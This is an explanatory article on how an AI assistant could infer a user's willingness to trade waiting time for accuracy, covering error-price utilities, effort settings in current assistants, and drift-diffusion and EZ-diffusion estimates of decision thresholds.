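# Inferring an individual user's speed-accuracy preferences from behavior

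## What an assistant would need to know about a user's trade-off

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer a question almost at once, or spend longer reasoning and make fewer mistakes on hard questions. People differ in which they want. Two users might send the same question about refunds for a cancelled flight. One is standing at the airline's desk and wants a usable answer in three seconds, while the other is at home drafting a complaint and would wait two minutes for a correct one. The assistant can't tell them apart from the text of the question, but it can observe their behavior, such as how quickly they reply, how long they wait before giving up, what they ask again and which settings they pick.

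In general, a person or machine that takes longer over a decision tends to make fewer errors. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off. A user's *speed-accuracy preference* is how much extra time they would accept for a given fall in the chance of error, in a given situation. The definition includes the situation because the two users above could easily be the same person on different days.

### The price of an error

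The simplest way to write down what a user wants is a utility, a score that is higher when the user is better off:

U = w × P(correct) − c × t

P(correct) is the chance that the answer is right, and w is how much worse off a wrong answer leaves the user than a right one. Each second of waiting leaves the user worse off by c. The *latency*, t, is how long the user waits for the full answer. (Latency can also mean the time until the first word appears, which may be much shorter.) More reasoning usually raises both P(correct) and t, and the best amount is whatever makes U largest.

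Dividing the score by c gives (w/c) × P(correct) − t. Because c is positive, this doesn't change which option scores highest, so the assistant needs to know only the ratio w/c, not w and c separately. A user who cared ten times as much about both errors and seconds would make the same choices. The ratio is the number of seconds of delay the user would accept to avoid one error, or the *acceptable delay per error*.

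Suppose the assistant can give a quick, medium or slow answer, and that one user would wait up to 100 seconds to avoid an error while another would wait up to an hour.

| Answer | Wait | Chance correct | Score at a price of 100 s | Score at a price of 3,600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 3 s | 80% | 77 | 2,877 |
| Medium | 20 s | 90% | 70 | 3,220 |
| Slow | 120 s | 95% | −25 | 3,300 |

Going from the quick answer to the medium one adds 17 seconds and lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points, so the user waits an average of 170 extra seconds for each error avoided. Going from medium to slow adds 2,000 seconds per error avoided. Each user should take every step that adds less waiting per error avoided than the most they would accept. The assistant therefore needs only a fairly rough estimate of that limit. Users with limits of 300 and 1,500 seconds should both get the medium answer,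 so mistaking one for the other does no harm. Mistaking a limit of 100 seconds for one of 3,600 does harm, because the assistant would give a slow answer to a user who should get a quick one.

The formula also shows that a user's willingness to wait depends on how much they expect the wait to reduce the chance of error. The assistant needs some idea of that expectation to infer how much the user values avoiding an error. If a user would wait two minutes to turn a certain error into a certain success, avoiding the error is worth at least 120 seconds to them. If they would wait just as long to cut the chance of error by only 15 percentage points, avoiding the error is worth at least 800 seconds.

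Researchers working on language model efficiency have arrived at much the same formula. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) scores each way of producing an answer by its accuracy, minus a weight times the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model generates), minus another weight times the latency. Accuracy has a weight of one, so one divided by the latency weight gives the number of seconds of waiting that count as much as one error. With a weight of 0.001 per second, that is 1,000 seconds. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a *router*, a component that decides which model, or how much reasoning, a request receives. Its reward is one weight times quality minus another times monetary cost, and the two weights always sum to one, so only their ratio matters. When they raised the cost weight from 0.2 to 0.8, the average cost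 fell from $0.074 to $0.015 and the average score declined. The router does not estimate the weights, which are drawn at random in training and must be supplied in use. Inference from behavior would have to supply them.

The most reasoning is not always best, even for a user who strongly wants to avoid errors. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts a similar weight on computation and finds that the best stopping point comes earlier as the weight rises. Even with the weight at zero, the best budget was below the largest one, because accuracy peaked and then fell, a pattern researchers call overthinking. Past the peak, more reasoning takes longer and leads to more errors, so no user should want it, however they weigh speed against accuracy.

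The weak part of the formula is that c is constant. The user at the airline desk may lose little from a fourth second and everything from an eleventh, if that is when the clerk turns to the next customer. With a deadline like that, the average wait matters less than the slowest answers. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reports how Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model from Anthropic, performed on decisions about when to stop. The share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at a low reasoning setting to 91.1% at a high one.

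Other users may mind each additional second less than the one before. *Tempora* (2026), an evaluation method for models that adapt while in use, multiplies accuracy by a factor that shrinks hyperbolically with delay. If value halves after ten seconds of extra delay, the next ten seconds remove only another sixth of the original value. The extra time a user would accept to avoid an error therefore grows with the delay, and at 80% accuracy it rises from 12.5 seconds per error with no extra delay to 37.5 after twenty seconds of it. So w/c is best understood as a local exchange rate, which is good for comparing options fairly close in time but unreliable when a deadline falls between them.

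Some evidence suggests that a short wait can even make people rate an answer more highly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants rated answers that came after 2 seconds as less thoughtful than those that came after 9 or 20 seconds (5.76 against 6.09 and 6.11), and rated usefulness highest at 9 seconds. The effects are small. Because the ratings measure only how good an answer seems, an assistant that learned from them alone might slow down without becoming more accurate.

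### Caution, patience and computation

Three quantities could be mistaken for how much a user cares about accuracy, and one can be high while another is low. The first is how cautious the user is in their own decisions, for instance how long they study two options before picking one. The second is how long they will wait for a machine. The third is how much computation the provider will pay for.

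Caution and patience differ because thinking demands more of a person than waiting does. For a person who is working something out, the *deliberation cost* includes mental effort as well as time. A person who waits for an assistant spends no effort on the problem and may not even lose the time. Google's *Release Notes* for its Gemini app describe a reasoning mode, Deep Think, that generally takes a few minutes and notifies the user when the response is ready. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) suggests that programmers have the assistant play a sound when it finishes a task. In both cases the user can do something else while waiting.

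The difference can be large. Say an error costs someone 600 points, a second of their time costs 1, and a second of hard thinking costs another 2. Their price of an error is 200 seconds when they do the thinking themselves and 600 when they sit and watch the assistant do it. If they turn to other work and lose only 0.2 points a second, it is 3,000. Same person, same error, and a fifteenfold range. Somebody who decides hastily because thinking tires them may be quite happy to let a machine think for longer, so an assistant that took the haste for impatience would serve them badly. (The freedom to do something else has its limits. Eight seconds is too short to start anything, and coming back to an interrupted task has a cost of its own.)

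An assistant's deliberation uses computation, which the provider pays for. More reasoning usually makes the user wait longer too, but computation and waiting time can move in opposite directions. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) studies a method in which a model writes several answers to one prompt and the system keeps the best. Suppose each answer takes five seconds and the model can write at most eight. If it writes all eight at once, the user waits about five seconds and the provider pays for eight answers. If it writes them one at a time and stops at the first good one, the provider may pay for only two or three, but the user waits forty seconds if none of the first seven is good. The paper's compromise is to write the answers in two batches.

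In *Late but Valuable*, moving from low to high reasoning raised the average cost of a decision from $0.00055 to $0.00075, or two hundredths of a cent. For a task that small, the user's deadline matters far more than the price. On long tasks the price can matter a good deal, and providers pass part of it on through usage limits. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* describes limits based on computation, which refresh every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. Such limits make a user's choices harder to interpret, because someone who picks a quick setting may be in a hurry or may be saving their allowance for later. Users also cannot always tell whose costs a router is minimizing. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, some suspected OpenAI of using GPT-5's router to steer expensive requests to cheaper models.

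### What the assistant can adjust

The most direct control is the *effort level*, a setting that influences how much an assistant reasons before it answers. *Effort*, Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude models still think about hard problems, but less than they would at a higher level, so waiting times vary within a level. Anthropic also warns that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5, and advises developers to test again when they switch. On Fable 5.2, its top general model, high effort already provides most of the gain in capability, and the maximum level often adds only a little. These differences are a reason to store a user's preference as the number of seconds they would wait to avoid one error, which, unlike an effort level, keeps its meaning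 when the model changes.

The assistant, or a router in front of it, can also switch models. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* describes Flash-Lite as built for speed, Flash as a balance of speed and reasoning, and Pro as the most advanced and generally the slowest.

Sometimes the most likely source of error is that the assistant has misunderstood the request, which a clarifying question might fix but more reasoning will not. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests this on requests for advice where the user has one to three preferences they have not mentioned. The assistant may ask one question per turn, for up to ten turns, and after each turn a judge checks whether its answer would now fit all of them. Each question takes effort from the user, who has to stop, read, think and type. Even if the user minds those seconds no more than waiting, a question that takes 20 seconds must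 cut the chance of error by more than 20 percentage points to be worth asking someone who would wait at most 100 seconds to avoid an error. For someone who would wait up to 3,600 seconds, a cut of a little over half a point is enough.

Or the assistant can give a quick answer and follow it with a checked one. ChatGPT already does something close to this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a response may begin while the model is still thinking, with more detail to follow. The user at the desk can leave with the first version while the user at home waits for the second, so the assistant hardly needs to tell them apart. The provider pays for the full reasoning either way. This works less well if people act on the quick version and never see the correction.

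### What users can set for themselves

By late 2026 all three of the big assistants let users choose an effort level, within bounds that depend on what they pay.

In ChatGPT the levels are Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Plus subscribers can go up to High, while Pro, Business and Enterprise customers get all five. Free and Go users have Instant, plus an option named Think for harder questions. OpenAI notes that on Plus and Pro, Instant does not switch to a higher level automatically when a request is complex, or when the user plainly states a preference by typing "think harder".

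Claude has five effort levels, from Low to Max, and one is the default for each model. Users can change the level at any point in a conversation, and the change takes effect with the next response. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, higher effort produces more thorough responses but takes longer and uses up users' limits faster.

Gemini offers low, medium and high effort, and adds Deep Think for subscribers to its two most expensive plans. Those subscribers also got Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model, in October 2026 (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). Li (2026) reported in *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels* that people without a plan could no longer choose a model as of that month and now get one named "Auto", though they gained the effort levels along with everyone else.

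Users don't state in any of these menus how many extra seconds they would wait to avoid an error, and few people could. The level a user chooses still shows that they preferred it to the levels next to it. But the choice may cover a whole conversation, and the stakes can change from one question to the next.

### From behavior to effort

An assistant that sets effort for one person without asking has to start from behavior such as response times, waiting, retries, choices and settings. It then needs a model of how a preference produces that behavior, because a slow reply can come from a careful person, a hard question or an interruption. For decisions between two options, psychologists' standard tool is the drift-diffusion model, which assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a *threshold*, the amount they require before responding. Fitting this model to someone's decisions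 gives an estimate of their threshold, which measures their caution. A model of waiting or of choices between settings can more directly estimate how long the person would wait to avoid an error. With that estimate, the assistant can pick an effort level using the arithmetic of the table above, provided it also knows how accurate and how slow each level will be on the current question. If it has only a threshold, it must first work out what the person's caution in their own decisions implies about how long they would wait for a machine's answer.

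## How the drift-diffusion model separates caution from ability

The drift-diffusion model (DDM) has separate numbers for a person's caution, for how quickly they gather useful evidence and for the time they spend on other things, such as reaching for the mouse. Researchers estimate these numbers from how often the person is right and how long their answers take. Roger Ratcliff introduced the model in 1978, and psychologists have since applied it to many kinds of quick choice between two options, such as whether a string of letters is a word or which way a cloud of dots is moving. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reviews how the model translates accuracy and response times into components of mental processing.

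### One decision, step by step

Suppose a person has to say whether "brone" is an English word. In the model, the evidence they gather is a single running total. They begin without leaning either way, so the total starts at a/2, halfway between boundaries at zero and a. They give the right answer if it rises to a and the wrong one if it falls to zero. The distance between the boundaries, a, is the threshold, and a more cautious person has a larger one.

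Two things move the total. The drift rate, v, pushes it toward the right answer at a steady average speed, while noise, with strength s, pushes it up and down at random. Over a short time Δt, the total changes by

v × Δt + s × √Δt × (a random number)

where the random number comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table follows one decision with v = 1, s = 1 and a = 1.4, in steps of 0.05 seconds. (Researchers use much finer steps.)

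| Time | Drift | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | | | 0.70 |
| 0.05 s | +0.05 | −0.12 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 s | +0.05 | −0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0.15 s | +0.05 | −0.08 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 s | +0.05 | +0.35 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 s | +0.05 | +0.19 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 s | +0.05 | −0.10 | 0.93 |
| 0.35 s | +0.05 | +0.27 | 1.25 |
| 0.40 s | +0.05 | +0.14 | 1.44 |

After 0.40 seconds the total has passed 1.4, so the person answers correctly. They also need time to see the letters and press a key. If this non-decision time is 0.30 seconds, the response takes 0.70 seconds altogether.

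If the same person sees the same evidence but is less cautious, with boundaries only 0.6 apart, the total starts at 0.30. After 0.10 seconds it has dropped by 0.33 to below zero, and the person gives the wrong answer. The early drop was noise, and the wider boundaries gave the drift time to overcome it. Drift adds up in proportion to time, while noise grows with the square root of time, so the typical noise is more than four times the drift after one step but equal to it after a full second.

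### How each quantity changes speed and accuracy

Over many decisions like this one, two formulas give the results:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−va/s²))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which for these inputs equals 2P − 1, where P is the chance of being right. The total ends a/2 above its starting point when the person is right and a/2 below it when they are wrong, so on average it moves (a/2) × (2P − 1) toward the right answer. Dividing that distance by the speed, v, gives the average time in the second formula.

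Evidence has no natural unit, so researchers fix s at some convenient value and measure everything else against it. Some use 1 and others 0.1, which makes every threshold and drift rate ten times smaller. (Everything below uses 1.)

| Drift rate v | Threshold a | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 80% | 0.42 s |
| 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 1.4 | 94% | 0.31 s |

Raising either the threshold or the drift rate makes a person more accurate, but a higher threshold makes them slower and a higher drift rate makes them faster. We can use this difference to separate caution from ability, but only if we measure both speed and accuracy. Accuracy depends only on the product of v and a, so a person with a drift rate of 2 and a threshold of 0.7 is also right 80% of the time, but decides in 0.11 seconds instead of 0.42.

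Drift rate depends on both a person's skill and the difficulty of the question, so a researcher can interpret it as ability only by giving everyone the same questions or questions of known difficulty.

### Estimating the threshold from three numbers

An assistant would have to work in the other direction, from behavior back to v and a. The simplest way is EZ-diffusion, a method that Wagenmakers, van der Maas and Grasman published in 2007. It needs the proportion of correct answers, P, and the mean and variance of a person's response times. When P is above one half, the formulas are:

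L = ln(P / (1 − P))

v = s × [L × (P²L − PL + P − ½) / variance]^¼

a = s² × L / v

non-decision time = mean response time − (a / 2v) × (2P − 1)

Suppose a person is right 80.2% of the time, and their response times have a mean of 0.723 seconds and a variance of 0.112 seconds squared. Then L, which equals va/s², is 1.399. Accuracy therefore determines the product of drift rate and threshold, and the variance is needed only to separate the two. The expression in brackets is 0.998, and its fourth root is 0.999, so v is about 1.0 and a is about 1.4. The mean decision time is then 0.423 seconds, which leaves 0.300 seconds for non-decision time.

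The method uses the variance of response times to separate the threshold from the drift rate because a fixed non-decision time adds the same amount to every response, which raises the mean but doesn't change the variance. If two people are equally accurate, the one whose response times vary more has the higher threshold and the lower drift rate.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the estimates depend heavily on the variance, which a few odd responses can change a great deal. If the person above looks away for ten seconds during one decision in a hundred, the variance rises to about 1.10 s². The formulas then give a threshold of 2.5 instead of 1.4 and a non-decision time of minus half a second, which is impossible. Even a three-second lapse would raise the threshold to 1.6. Researchers remove such responses before fitting, but they have to decide what counts as a lapse.

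Converting units incorrectly is another easy mistake. *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, an online calculator, comes with a warning that a variance in squared milliseconds must be divided by a million to get squared seconds. Someone who divided by a thousand, as they would for the mean, would get a threshold of 7.9. L is infinite for a person who makes no errors, so researchers usually treat them as having made half an error.

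The formulas turn any three plausible inputs into three outputs, even if the person didn't decide in the way the model assumes, so none of these problems produces an error message. A researcher can check some of the assumptions separately. For example, in this simple version of the model, wrong answers should take as long as right ones.

### Why slow does not mean careful

The three people below all take 1.06 seconds on average.

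| | Threshold | Drift rate | Non-decision time | Mean response | Standard deviation | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 s | 1.06 s | 0.58 s | 88% |
| Ben | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 s | 1.06 s | 0.33 s | 80% |
| Cleo | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 s | 1.06 s | 0.61 s | 71% |

Ana is the most careful. Ben decides much faster than Ana but spends more time on steps other than deciding, perhaps because he is using a phone with small buttons. Cleo finds the questions harder. An assistant that had only their average response times would treat all three alike, and if it interpreted slow responses as caution, it would misjudge Ben the most. It could tell them apart if it also had their accuracy and the spread of their response times.

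Ben's case is plausible. *Model Complexity in Diffusion Modeling* (Lerche and Voss, 2016) used data from 105 people who decided whether strings of letters were words and whether they had seen pictures before. The average threshold was 1.42 for words and 1.60 for pictures, and the average non-decision time was 0.48 and 0.61 seconds, respectively. With the average drift rates for the word task, the formula above gives a decision time of about 0.2 seconds, so most of the response time on that task was spent on something other than weighing the evidence.

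An assistant can't cancel out a person's caution by measuring how much longer they take on hard questions than on easy ones, because that difference also depends on caution. Suppose two people differ only in caution, and both have a drift rate of 2 on easy questions and 1 on hard ones. The less cautious person, with a threshold of 1.4, takes 0.11 seconds longer on hard questions, and their error rate rises by 14 percentage points. The more cautious person, with a threshold of 2.0, takes 0.28 seconds longer, and their error rate rises by 10 points. The more cautious person therefore looks worse at hard questions by response time but better by error rate, although both have the same ability.

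*Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs Explained* (Hedge, Powell and colleagues, 2018) covers 114 comparisons between an easier and a harder condition, from 43 studies. If the extra time and extra errors in the harder condition both measured ability, people with more of one should have more of the other. The correlation between them averaged 0.17 and ranged from −0.45 to 0.78. In simulations with four different models, differences in ability raised the correlation and differences in caution lowered it. A typical group of people differs in both, which explains the low and variable correlation.

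### What plays the threshold's part in other models

The DDM is one of several sequential-sampling models. In each, a person stops gathering evidence when it reaches some level, so each model has a counterpart to the DDM's *a*. These counterparts are on different scales and aren't interchangeable.

In a race model, each answer has its own running total of evidence, and the first total to reach the threshold wins. Evidence for one answer need not count against the other, whereas in the DDM it does. The best-known race model of this kind is the linear ballistic accumulator. Its totals rise in straight lines, without noise, within a single decision, but their rates and starting points vary from one decision to the next. Caution depends on how far the threshold, b, lies above the range of starting points, so a value of b means little on its own. For example, if the total for the right answer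 starts at 100 and rises by 0.7 per millisecond, while the total for the wrong answer starts at 200 and rises by 0.3, the right answer wins after 429 milliseconds when b is 400. When b is 250, the wrong answer wins after 167 milliseconds because its total started higher.

Other race models keep the moment-to-moment noise. Smith (2023), in *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited*, compared the standard DDM with three of them on two benchmark datasets. Two fitted appreciably worse. In the third, the totals stay positive and level off at high values, as the firing rates of real neurons do. It fitted about as well as the DDM but was more complicated. This is a good reason to start with the DDM, but it doesn't prove that people keep a single running total.

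Some tasks include a misleading cue. In the flanker task, a person reports which way the middle arrow points while the surrounding arrows point the other way, and their errors tend to be fast. The diffusion model for conflict tasks explains these fast errors by adding a brief burst of evidence for the answer the cue suggests. The threshold is still the distance between two boundaries, but caution has a further benefit because a cautious person is still undecided when the burst has faded. A dialog box that highlights the wrong button might have a similar effect on its users.

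Many of the choices people make with an assistant have no right answer, such as which of two hotels to book. Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, models these choices. A person's attention moves between the options' attributes, perhaps from price to location and back, and each shift changes a running preference. They choose when that preference reaches a threshold. Someone with a low threshold may book the cheaper hotel because price came to mind first. The running preference can also leak, so that older evidence counts for less. According to Smith, earlier work found that adding leakage did not improve the fit of a model with one running total and two boundaries, but somewhat improved the fit of a race model.

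### How many decisions an estimate needs

Researchers test whether a method can be trusted by checking its *parameter recovery*. They simulate decisions with known values of v, a and the other parameters, apply the method to the simulated data and see whether its estimates match those values.

The simplest methods work well on clean data. For the person with a threshold of 1.4 and a drift rate of 1, the EZ estimate of the threshold has a standard error of about 0.15 after 50 decisions, 0.11 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. In the data that Lerche and Voss used, the standard deviation of thresholds between people was 0.32 for words and 0.36 for pictures. So a hundred decisions should be enough to tell a cautious person from a hasty one, if every decision follows the model. Mixing easy and hard questions has little effect on the estimate. If half the questions have a drift rate of 2 and half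 a drift rate of 0.5, fitting EZ to all of them together still gives a threshold of 1.38.

The full DDM needs more data because it has seven parameters. Four are the threshold, the drift rate, the non-decision time and the starting point, which need not be midway between the boundaries. The other three describe how much the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time vary from one decision to the next. Researchers added this variation because wrong answers are often slower or faster than right ones. Variation in the drift rate produces slow errors, because most errors then happen when the drift rate is low and decisions take longer. Variation in the starting point produces fast errors, because most errors then happen when the starting point is close to the wrong boundary.

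Lerche and Voss tested whether estimating the extra parameters is worthwhile. They used the seven-parameter model to simulate data sets of between 24 and 5,000 decisions, then fitted models with three, four, five and seven parameters. Some data sets also included a few responses that were too fast or too slow to come from the model, as real data sets often do. In most conditions the seven-parameter model did not give the best estimates, even though it had generated the data. A five-parameter model that held the drift rate and starting point constant across decisions usually did better. In a second simulation, based on estimates from real people, the seven-parameter model caught up only at 5,000 decisions with two of the three fitting methods.

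The full model's extra parameters are hard to estimate because they depend largely on errors, which are rare. A person who is right 95% of the time makes only five errors in a hundred decisions, and those five must be used to estimate whether errors are slower or faster than correct answers, and by how much. If that estimate is wrong, it also distorts the estimates of threshold and drift rate. A simpler model is wrong in a small and fairly consistent way, which matters less when comparing people. However, Lerche and Voss recommend keeping the variation in non-decision time with some fitting methods, because it helps account for guesses made before the person has looked properly.

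All these methods also describe a person's average behavior over many decisions, which makes them unreliable for inferring the rule someone followed on any particular one, as Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026) point out. If a user is hasty in the morning and careful in the afternoon, the model estimates a single threshold somewhere in between, unless the assistant separates the two periods and has enough decisions from each.

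### Borrowing information from other people

An assistant with a million users, unlike a psychologist with 30 volunteers, can learn how thresholds vary across the population and use that to interpret the few decisions it has from a new user. *Hierarchical Bayesian* fitting does this by estimating everyone's parameters together, assuming they come from a common distribution. HDDM, a widely used program, works this way.

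Suppose thresholds average 1.4 across users, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the estimate from one user's own decisions is 2.0, with a standard error of 0.15. The hierarchical estimate is a weighted average of 2.0 and 1.4. The weight on the user's own estimate is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.15²), or 0.8, so the hierarchical estimate is 1.88. If the user had made far fewer decisions and the standard error were 0.33, the weight would fall to 0.45 and the hierarchical estimate to 1.67.

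This pull toward the average makes extreme estimates from a handful of decisions much rarer and reduces the error for most users. It also gives the assistant a measure of its uncertainty, so the assistant can avoid acting on a guess. But the method adds no information about the individual user, so an estimate based on only a few decisions mostly describes other people, and it is least accurate for users who really are unusual. The choice of population also matters. A surgeon might have a very different threshold from the average user, and if the method grouped her with everyone else, it would need more of her decisions to estimate that threshold accurately.

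### Thresholds that fall during a decision

So far the threshold has stayed constant throughout a decision. People may instead settle for less evidence as time passes, especially with a deadline approaching. Caution is then a curve that takes at least two numbers to describe, such as a starting height, θ, and a rate of decline, λ. *Non-decision time-informed collapsing threshold diffusion model* (Rasanan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) studies two such curves. In one, the threshold after t seconds of deciding is θ/(1 + λt), and in the other it is θ × exp(−λt). Here θ is the initial distance from the starting point to each boundary, so the boundaries begin 2θ apart.

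These curves are hard to recover from choices and response times, because researchers can't observe when the deciding starts. If a person responds after one second, how far the threshold had fallen by then depends on how much of that second was non-decision time.

A mistake about caution can easily hide a small mistake about non-decision time. The first curve has θ = 1.5, λ = 1 and a non-decision time of 0.30 seconds. At a response time of one second, the person has been deciding for 0.70 seconds and the threshold has fallen to 0.88. With a non-decision time of 0.40 seconds, θ = 1.36 and λ = 0.91, the threshold is the same at one second and at every other response time. The data can still help a little in telling the two cases apart, because the second person has 0.10 seconds less to gather evidence.

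In simulations with 500 decisions per person, Rasanan and colleagues could not recover the starting threshold of either curve from choices and response times alone. When they also gave the model a noisy measurement of non-decision time for each decision, the estimates came close to the true values. For the exponential curve, 100 decisions were enough, but estimating the other curve's rate of decline took more than 250.

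For real people, the measurements came from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. In two existing experiments, with 26 and 25 participants, the signals gave a rough estimate of when each person began and finished weighing the evidence. The rest of the response time was non-decision time. Models with this information fitted better than those without it. Most participants' thresholds appeared to fall, even when they were told to focus on accuracy.

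When Rasanan and colleagues repeated their simulations with a fitting method based on neural networks, it recovered the models without EEG noticeably better, so part of the original failure came from the fitting rather than the data. A reviewer of the revised version of *Non-decision time-informed collapsing threshold diffusion model* argued that extra information should make the estimates more reliable, but can't make the same model fit the same behavior better unless the original search had missed the best solution. The reviewer also worried that an EEG measure that was consistently too long or too short would directly bias the estimated curve. In the simulations, overstating non-decision time did make both the starting threshold and its rate of decline look smaller than they are.

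A falling threshold may also be an artifact of fitting the wrong model. *Differences in Evidence Representations Give Rise to the Illusion of Collapsing Choice Boundaries* reports that when the DDM is fitted to data from race models with constant thresholds, the fits systematically favor a falling threshold. The mismatch between models can also make a difference in drift rate look like a difference in caution, or the reverse. An assistant that used the wrong model could therefore misjudge a user however much data it had.

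EEG is impractical for most users. A simpler way to measure non-decision time is a task with only one possible response, in which a person presses a button as soon as something appears. The response time includes seeing and pressing but no choosing. An assistant could measure how quickly someone presses "Continue" when there is nothing to decide, although this would leave out the time they need to read the options when they do have a choice.

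### How little of an assistant's log qualifies

To estimate a threshold with the DDM, an assistant needs many decisions of roughly the same kind by the same person. Each should be a single short judgment between two options, and somebody has to know which option was right. Hajimohammadi and colleagues (2026) note that people have also gathered evidence accurately over tens of seconds, but this was in special tasks where the evidence arrived in a few separate pieces.

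Most of what users do with an assistant doesn't meet the first condition, because typing requests, reading answers and asking follow-up questions aren't choices between two options. The time between an answer and the next message may also include reading, thinking, typing and unrelated activities.

Choices between two drafts look more promising, but they take long to read and have no right answer. Suppose that reading time has a standard deviation of five seconds. It then adds 25 s² to the variance, over 200 times as much as the deciding does in the earlier example. For a person whose threshold is really 1.4, EZ-diffusion would give 5.4, even if somebody could say which draft was right. (Response times can still help to show how strongly a user prefers one draft, which is a different use of the same models.)

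Permission requests are closer to the quick, repeated two-way choices that the drift-diffusion model describes. A programmer working with a coding agent may approve or refuse dozens of actions a day, often within a second or two. But if she approves nearly all of them, her log contains few refusals to learn from, and the assistant rarely finds out which approvals were mistakes. It also can't tell a quick judgment from a habit of clicking "Yes" without looking. When a suggestion appears while someone is typing, the user accepts it by pressing a key but often rejects it just by continuing to type, so the rejection has no definite time.

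Practice quizzes would probably provide the best data. A student revising for an exam with an assistant might answer 20 true-or-false questions a day, and the assistant knows the answers. If the questions are short, a school week would provide the hundred decisions that a simple model needs. An assistant could also ask users to take a test made for the purpose, such as deciding whether strings of letters are words. A hundred of these decisions, at about a second each with a second's pause in between, would take nearly three and a half minutes, which is longer than many of the waits the assistant would be trying to shorten.

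## From a threshold to the price a person puts on an error

With enough suitable decisions, an assistant can estimate a user's threshold, which is how much evidence they gather before answering. But it can't infer from the threshold alone how much time they would give up to avoid a mistake. Someone might have a high threshold because mistakes matter a lot to them, or because they have never noticed that a lower one would serve them better. To infer the preference, the assistant has to assume something about how people choose thresholds. The usual assumption is that each person chooses the threshold that serves them best overall.

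### Working out the price

If each second of deciding costs c and each error costs w, the average cost of a decision is

c × mean decision time + w × error rate

A higher threshold makes the first part larger and the second part smaller. Take a person with a drift rate of 1 (and s = 1, as before). Raising their threshold from 1.3 to 1.4 adds 0.051 seconds to the mean decision time and cuts the error rate by 1.63 percentage points, which works out at 3.1 seconds per error avoided. Raising it again, from 1.4 to 1.5, takes 3.5 seconds per error avoided. If the person has settled on 1.4, the first step was worth it to them and the second was not, so the price they put on an error is somewhere between 3.1 and 3.5 seconds. Making the steps smaller and smaller gives an exact formula:

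w/c = (s²/v²) × (va/s² + sinh(va/s²))

Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. For this person the price is 1.4 + sinh(1.4), or 3.3 seconds.

The psychologist Ward Edwards published the underlying condition in 1965. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) derives it again and compares it with the best thresholds for other goals. Its equation uses z, the distance from the starting point to either boundary, which equals a/2. Substituting that value gives the formula above.

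The price depends on drift rate as well as on the threshold:

| Threshold | Price at v = 0.5 | Price at v = 1 | Price at v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5.8 s | 3.3 s | 2.7 s |
| 2.0 | 8.7 s | 5.6 s | 7.8 s |

When the drift rate is low, useful evidence arrives slowly, so a person who uses a threshold of 1.4 must be willing to spend a lot of time to avoid each error. When the drift rate is high, evidence arrives faster, but there are fewer errors left to avoid. At a threshold of 2.0, a person with a drift rate of 2 is already right 98% of the time, and avoiding each remaining error takes them longer than it would take someone with a drift rate of 1.

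Ana, Ben and Cleo all took 1.06 seconds on average, and Ana had the highest threshold. But Cleo cares most about avoiding errors. To her, an error is as bad as a delay of 7.7 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for Ana and 3.3 for Ben. Cleo finds the questions hard and keeps at them anyway. An assistant that ranked the three by threshold would wrongly put Ana first.

The formula also converts a price into a threshold. A person who always prices an error at 3.3 seconds should use a threshold of 0.81 when the drift rate is 0.5, 1.40 when it is 1, 1.51 when it is 2 and 1.14 when it is 4. If the drift rate is zero, they should guess at once, because waiting brings no information. Someone with a steady preference would therefore seem more cautious on some questions than on others.

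These prices are small because an error in a word test has almost no consequences. They are also measured in seconds the person spends deciding, which takes effort, rather than seconds spent waiting for a machine.

### How fragile the estimate is

Bogacz and colleagues also give a version of the condition that needs only the error rate and the mean decision time. For a person who is right between 75% and 95% of the time, the price is between 7 and 9.5 times their mean decision time. This is a handy check, but misestimating non-decision time by 0.1 seconds changes the price by 0.7 to 0.95 seconds.

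The multiple rises steeply for very accurate people, from 15 at 98% correct to 24 at 99%, though these accuracies differ by only one error in a hundred decisions.

With EZ-diffusion, the estimated price is proportional to the standard deviation of the response times, so unusual responses affect it even more than they affect the threshold. The occasional ten-second lapses that raised the estimated threshold from 1.4 to 2.5 would raise the estimated price from 3.3 seconds to more than 10.

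### What an experiment makes an error cost

Inferring how much errors matter to a person from their threshold assumes that the person chose a good one. Researchers can test this only if they know how much an error should matter, so they have to set the penalty themselves. One way is to penalize both time and errors. Bogacz and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by Jerome Busemeyer and Amnon Rapoport that did this, in which participants chose thresholds close to those that minimized the total penalty. In another experiment, people saw medical test results one at a time until they were ready to make a diagnosis. Their thresholds moved close to the best value, but it took hundreds of trials.

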